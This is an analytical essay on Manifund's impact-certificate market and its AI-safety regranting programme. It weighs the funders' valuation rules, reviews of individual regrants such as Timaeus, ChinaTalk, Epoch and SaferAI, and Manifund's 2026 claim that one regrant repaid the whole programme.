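The five funders in the 2024 market were to value a finished project by dividing the amount they would have granted in advance by the chance of success they would have given it. If LTFF would have granted $20,000 for a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it would pay $40,000 for the certificate if the conference went well. A commenter named Zach argued under Manifund's announcement of the market that the design was flawed.

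Suppose Alice's project costs $1 and will certainly produce results worth $10 to a funder. With an ordinary grant, the funder spends $1 and has $9 left for other things. If the funder instead buys the certificate for $10, the $9 surplus goes to the investors, or to Alice if she has kept her shares. Zach would rather have left that money with LTFF and the other funds.

Weinberg replied that the funders were not supposed to pay what results were "truly" worth to them. If they followed the rule, they would keep the same surplus as with ordinary grants and know more when they paid. Alice's certificate would cost $1 under the rule, since her project was certain to succeed.

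Zach then described a project that costs $10 and has a 1% chance of producing $100 of value. Its expected value is only $1, so no funder would support it in advance. An investor who thinks the odds are better pays for it, and it succeeds. Weinberg thought the funder should then pay $100, though she added that each funder might handle such cases differently. A funder that judged the odds correctly would not overspend on average, because it would pay nothing for the 99% of such projects that fail. Zach answered that paying the full value still left no surplus, and that investors might feel misled if nobody knew which method the funders would use.

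Weinberg was right that the funder would not pay more than the results were worth, but this doesn't answer Zach's point about surplus. Her two answers also rely on different rules. Dividing the cost by the probability gives $1,000 in Zach's example (10 ÷ 0.01), ten times what the result is worth. The rule sets too high a price whenever a project's expected value is below its cost, and those are exactly the projects a funder would have rejected on their merits. For them, the funder has to pay based on the result's value instead.

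A micro-regrantor in the same thread gave a better defence. ACX Grants had already declined the chance to fund these projects cheaply, so investors could profit only by predicting ACX Grants' later opinion better than ACX Grants itself could. He doubted that they would, and was unsure whether the other four funders had also had that earlier chance.

The choice of rule greatly affects investors' returns. Suppose a project needs $5,000 and raises it by selling a quarter of its certificate, the average share in the 2024 market. A funder that would have granted the project $5,000 when it had even odds of success pays $10,000 if it succeeds. The investors receive a quarter of this, $2,500, so they lose half their money even if the project succeeds. At these valuations, they could profit only if funders paid for value rather than cost, which Zach objected to.

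### The prizes due in 2025

There appears to be no public record that any of the five funders has paid for a certificate from the 2024 market. Alexander announced 42 new direct grants in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (October 2025) but wrote that he hadn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet". He promised to announce them once they happened, and expected the next grants round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027. Manifund's page for the 2024 round, *ACX Grants 2024*, lists no prizes and describes the funders only as having "expressed interest" in giving them.

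In May 2024, Manifund concluded that it had found no case where certificates led to better funding decisions. The 2024 market could not have provided one, because nobody had yet judged its results. By then, only two rounds, the mini-grants and the Community Fund, had both attracted investors and reached final valuations. They paid out about $47,000 in total, and Morawski's class accounted for more than a third of the value the judges originally found in the mini-grants. These rounds were far too small to show whether investors choose better than grantmakers.

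They are better evidence that investors were hard to attract, though the terms gave people little reason to invest. Prizes were mostly small or uncertain, and the one large prize was for essays that people had already written. Manifund has not tried a large, guaranteed prize for work that needs money to get started.

In a forum thread, *When will ACX 2025 grant applications open?*, a commenter named Jason argued that funders would know little more about some of the 2024 projects after a year. Investors would then only be guessing how grantmakers would later judge much the same information. Manifund agreed that the market would provide little value in that case, but expected enough new information to emerge.

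By 2026 Chen accepted that the small tests had failed. He wrote in Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?* that impact markets were not worth the complication at that scale, because few people have the skills of a good start-up investor and coordination takes a lot of work. When he proposed a session on the subject at a conference that year, nobody signed up. A commenter objected that people have little incentive to do good work for a later reward unless they are sure someone will pay. Chen replied that Manifund had never done really large retroactive funding and had little money of its own to spend.

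He still considers impact markets the best known system for coordinating philanthropy at scale. In the meantime, he recommends that founders of charitable projects set up ordinary companies, because funders can buy real shares in a company and large donors can pay it for good results. Manifund also plans demonstrations with fake dollars. Its *When you donate can matter more than where* compares early donations to investments.

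## Looking back at the regrants: the 2025 review and the 2026 claims of success

Manifund does not appear to have published an annual review for 2024 or 2025. Its newsletter, *The Fox Says* (2026), published no issues between September 2025 and March 2026, and the March issue reviewed the first year of Mox, a co-working and events space in San Francisco that Chen is also building. In a shorter piece on the regrants, *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Jesse Richardson picked out three AI safety regrants he thought were excellent and three he thought were a poor fit for the programme.

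Richardson had recently joined Manifund from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and he described the post as "low-confidence, hot takes". According to Manifund's dashboard, regrantors had made about 185 grants worth $3.1 million before the 2025 cycle began. The six projects he reviewed are a small sample of those grants, but they had received about $740,000, roughly a quarter of the money. Of that, $189,000 went to the projects he praised and $550,000 to the ones he doubted.

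### Three small projects that took off

Richardson was looking for young projects that needed money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might miss, and that a regrantor was unusually well placed to judge. Timaeus is the clearest case. In August 2023 it was a group of researchers with a six-month plan to study developmental interpretability, which means trying to understand a neural network by watching structure form inside it during training. The plan drew on singular learning theory, the subject of Farrugia-Roberts's grant the month before. Four regrantors gave the group $143,200. Hubinger, who had mentored its co-founder Jesse Hoogland at MATS, gave the most. Richardson wrote that a donor could have known from public information that Hubinger was an expert, but not that Hoogland was worth backing.

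Timaeus and its collaborators have since published many papers, held a conference and given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The grant was meant to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing, and Richardson thought it clearly was. He also wrote that he wasn't well placed to judge the approach's chances, so his assessment is based more on the group's productivity than on its science.

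ChinaTalk received $37,000 from Becker and Hubinger. Two people had previously run it part-time on $35,000 a year. Becker said it was short of money because philanthropists were scared of anything to do with China and advertisers could be nervous too, and Richardson found this persuasive. By the time of the review, its subscribers had risen from 26,000 to 51,000, and it had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before the rest of the Western press noticed. Manifund says ChinaTalk has since raised money from Coefficient Giving and others.

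The third was Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research, an update of one he had co-written in 2023. Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000, enough for the basic version. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff saw Manifund's post about the project, and other donors gave $12,000. The survey came out in December 2024 and got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as its predecessor. Leech had also planned a glossy report for policymakers, but Open Philanthropy declined to fund it and it never appeared. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant if he had known all this, though Nanda was less enthusiastic.

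Manifund now simplifies this story by writing that its post led Coefficient Giving "to fund the rest". By Richardson's account, other donors gave more than twice as much as Coefficient did. The point about publicity still holds, because a public listing brought in a funder who hadn't known about the project.

### Three grants that may not have needed a regrantor

All three grants that Richardson doubted came from people the anonymous donor D had picked in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark. Because the details were confidential, the grant could not attract other funders, and people could learn little about the field from it. Epoch already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, but Aschenbrenner said none of it was for this project. This made Richardson wonder whether Epoch and its funders considered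 the project less valuable than Epoch's other work.

He also worried that the benchmark might do harm. AI companies increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers, and hard questions with checkable answers are useful for that. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had sole access to most of it. Richardson couldn't tell whether the new benchmark would work the same way, because the grant's public page didn't include that information. This complaint is more serious than the others, because public write-ups were supposed to help with grants like this one, which one person made in secret and which could harm everybody else.

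Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication that his own Center for AI Safety was starting. It launched as AI Frontiers, and he became its editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the articles and thought the money was reasonably spent. But a grant like this one offers nothing to donors who trust Hendrycks to spot good work outside his own organisation, and those who admire the organisation can give to it directly.

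Hendrycks disputed his place on the list. He said that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old and that his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark would have been a better example, because it had similar characteristics and more time had passed. That grant, $190,000 in January 2024, paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. WMDP is now the standard test for researchers trying to remove dangerous information from models, and in 2026 Manifund listed the grant among its greatest successes. Richardson had questioned whether the money needed to pass through a regrantor at all, and the grant's success doesn't settle that. But it does suggest that a donor who cared only about results would have been wrong to avoid such grants.

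Adam Gleave's $100,000 grant to SaferAI, which works on managing the risks of AI, drew the mildest criticism. Richardson feared that SaferAI was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could handle, a concern that Gleave had also raised, as had SaferAI in its proposal. Richardson was happier with paying its director a salary than with hiring more junior staff. Gleave stood by the grant, calling SaferAI one of very few policy groups with any traction in the EU and the only one he could think of in France. SaferAI also couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Richardson had noted that SaferAI had several other backers, but Gleave's reply seems stronger, because regranting exists partly to support organisations that the main funder can't.

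### Chen's warning signs and the 2025 programme

Chen added that he was grateful for all three grants and thought some of the recipients deserved much more money. His complaint was that they looked like late top-ups to established companies, when he wanted regrants to resemble an investor's early bet on someone undervalued. He saw four warning signs in them:

- the regrant was large, at $100,000 or more
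- the recipient was established and already had plenty of money
- only one regrantor contributed
- that regrantor was extraordinarily busy

He then took back much of this. He said putting a whole budget into one bet is sometimes right, and a proven organisation may use an extra dollar better than a new one. Most regrants have a single backer anyway. Busy people are often busy because they are good, and famous names help Manifund raise money. He ended by saying it was really hard to know.

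The signs do seem to be poor guides to quality. Hendrycks's WMDP grant, for example, was large and had one backer, who was running a research organisation at the time. The signs are more useful for identifying money that could have come from somewhere else, and the second sign matters far more than the others for this. Becker had made much the same point after the first year, when he objected to how much had gone to MATS, Apollo and LTFF.

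Manifund had announced its 2025 programme shortly before Richardson's review, and the advice in the announcement follows the same thinking. Manifund told its regrantors that good regrants are often local, small and fast. A local grant goes to someone the regrantor knows but Open Philanthropy doesn't. A small one goes to an organisation that has raised less than about $1 million. A fast one covers something that can't wait, such as travel or computing. Manifund gave Hubinger's grant to MATS as the example of what to avoid, and preferred the grants he made to researchers he had mentored there.

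Manifund also wanted regrantors who could spend at least five hours a month on the work, and it mostly avoided professional grantmakers. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, which rarely considers grants below $200,000, because a Manifund budget let him make smaller and riskier grants.

Manifund had raised $2.25 million by the time of the announcement and named ten regrantors, including Becker, Leech and Nanda. In the end, 13 people gave away about $2 million. Manifund's dashboard lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026. About three-quarters were for $10,000 or less, but four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the money. The largest was Nanda's $200,000 for Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Four other regrantors brought Forethought's total to $365,000. Nanda had asked Forethought to apply, so in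 this case he was seeking out opportunities, as Manifund hoped regrantors would.

All these judgements rest on opinion, and Chen wanted numbers. Several of Manifund's most popular projects were videos about AI safety, so in September 2025 Abramovitch and Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* proposed comparing them by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The measure multiplies the minutes people spent watching by three ratings: how valuable the audience was, how well the message got across, and how far the evaluator agreed with it. Good channels scored 150 to 300 per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. Michaël Trazzi, who had a Manifund grant for short videos, replied that they had understated his watch time tenfold. Abramovitch said he had estimated it from the view counts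 Trazzi sent him. Better data would fix that, but it wouldn't answer a commenter called lilly, who compared viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. A video reduces risk only if somebody does something after watching it, and the study did not measure what viewers did.

### Did one regrant repay the whole programme?

In 2026 Manifund set out to raise between $2 million and $5 million for another round. It argued that a programme that aims for rare successes can prove its worth with only a few. To find its successes, it asked Claude Cowork, an AI tool, to rank the past regrants with hindsight, then adopted six of the tool's top eight.

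Some of these look good however they are judged. Chen's $2,500 was the first funding for Neuronpedia, which began as a game and became a set of open-source tools that Anthropic and DeepMind use to study how models work internally. Joseph Bloom, whose grant Abramovitch had rated ten out of ten, worked with Neuronpedia and now leads research on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. The boldest claim, however, was about Timaeus.

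Timaeus had announced in June that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit its leaders founded with researchers from the same British institute. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund (2026) asked what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution, or $32 million of the grant, which is about 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. At the same multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million in all of Manifund's regranting budgets to date.

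Manifund said that, for simplicity, it treated each year's donations as a single funding round and assumed that every round sold the same share of the project. Under the second assumption, each sale of new shares would reduce the part of the project that earlier donors own, but Manifund's calculation leaves this out. If each round sold 20%, the early donors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original share after the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their stake would be worth $3.9 million, and the claim would fail.

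Other changes raise or lower the result. The recalculations below are not Manifund's. Every row after the first starts from Manifund's figures and changes one or more assumptions.

| Assumptions | Value of the 2023 regrants |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own | $7.6m |
| Three later rounds each sell 20% | $3.9m |
| The same, with half of Resolution credited to Timaeus | $9.8m |
| Manifund's own, counting only the guaranteed part of the grant | $5.15m |
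| Three later rounds each sell 20%, guaranteed part only | $2.6m |
| The regrants count as a separate first round that sold 20%, and four later rounds did the same | $13.1m |

The guaranteed part matters because, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million of the money is firm. The other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The last row is included because Manifund's first assumption is unfavorable to Manifund. The regrantors paid in August 2023, before SFF paid that autumn, so in a real market the regrantors would probably have got a better price.

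The result depends most on how much credit Timaeus deserves. With three later rounds at 20% and the full $160 million, the regrants break even if Timaeus accounts for about 27% of Resolution. Four of the seven founders Resolution named at its launch came from Timaeus, which would support a share of about half. But Resolution's research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the British institute, and Manifund set Timaeus's share at 20% partly because Irving might deserve much of the credit. So the claim could well be right on its own terms.

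The investment terms are the weaker part of the claim. A start-up's investors pay according to the profits they expect, whereas the size of a grant depends heavily on what the recipient plans to spend. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and a lot of computing power. Three people who solved the same problem with pen and paper would need much less money, so an early grant to them would show a far worse return. Resolution also describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail", so the $160 million reflects one funder's hopes for work that mostly hasn't happened. Funders also have far more money for AI safety than they had in 2023, which raises the apparent return on any early grant to a group that lasted.

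Manifund also chose Timaeus as its example after seeing how it turned out. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because Manifund compares one successful grant with the cost of the whole programme, which in effect counts every other grant as worthless. But the comparison is little evidence of whether regrantors choose better than anyone else. By the same arithmetic, SFF's $455,000 grant to Timaeus in 2023 would now be worth about $24 million, and SFF makes its decisions without Manifund's regrantors.

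The regrants' impact also depends on what would have happened without them. Unlike an investor, who keeps the profit even if others would have bought the same shares, a donor who funds something others would have funded has mostly saved them money. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, though he didn't consider it guaranteed. Hoogland gave Manifund more credit. He was fairly sure that its support, and the regrantors' public reasons for it, had played a significant role in persuading SFF and others to fund Timaeus.

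One commenter on the Manifund post proposed paying for this kind of help. If a large funder later backed a project, part of its grant would repay the small funder that funded it first. Small donors would then have a reason to support projects they expect Coefficient Giving to fund eventually, instead of a reason to hold back as they do now. Someone pointed out in reply that SFF already does something similar. The scheme also wouldn't need outside investors, whom Manifund's own impact markets had struggled to attract.

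The regrants' most plausible effect was to let Timaeus start research months earlier. Hoogland said they did, and the dates fit, since SFF's money came later that autumn. Manifund argues that months could be decisive, citing *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates its research. If that is roughly right, having an alignment group three months further along at that point could be worth far more than $143,000. This argument holds even if SFF would have funded Timaeus anyway, but it assumes that Timaeus was still months ahead of where it would otherwise have been when it joined Resolution.

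Regranting's advantage in speed may also be shrinking. Manifund can get money into a recipient's account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation, which in 2023 was far faster than most funders could manage. Coefficient Giving confirmed $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution.
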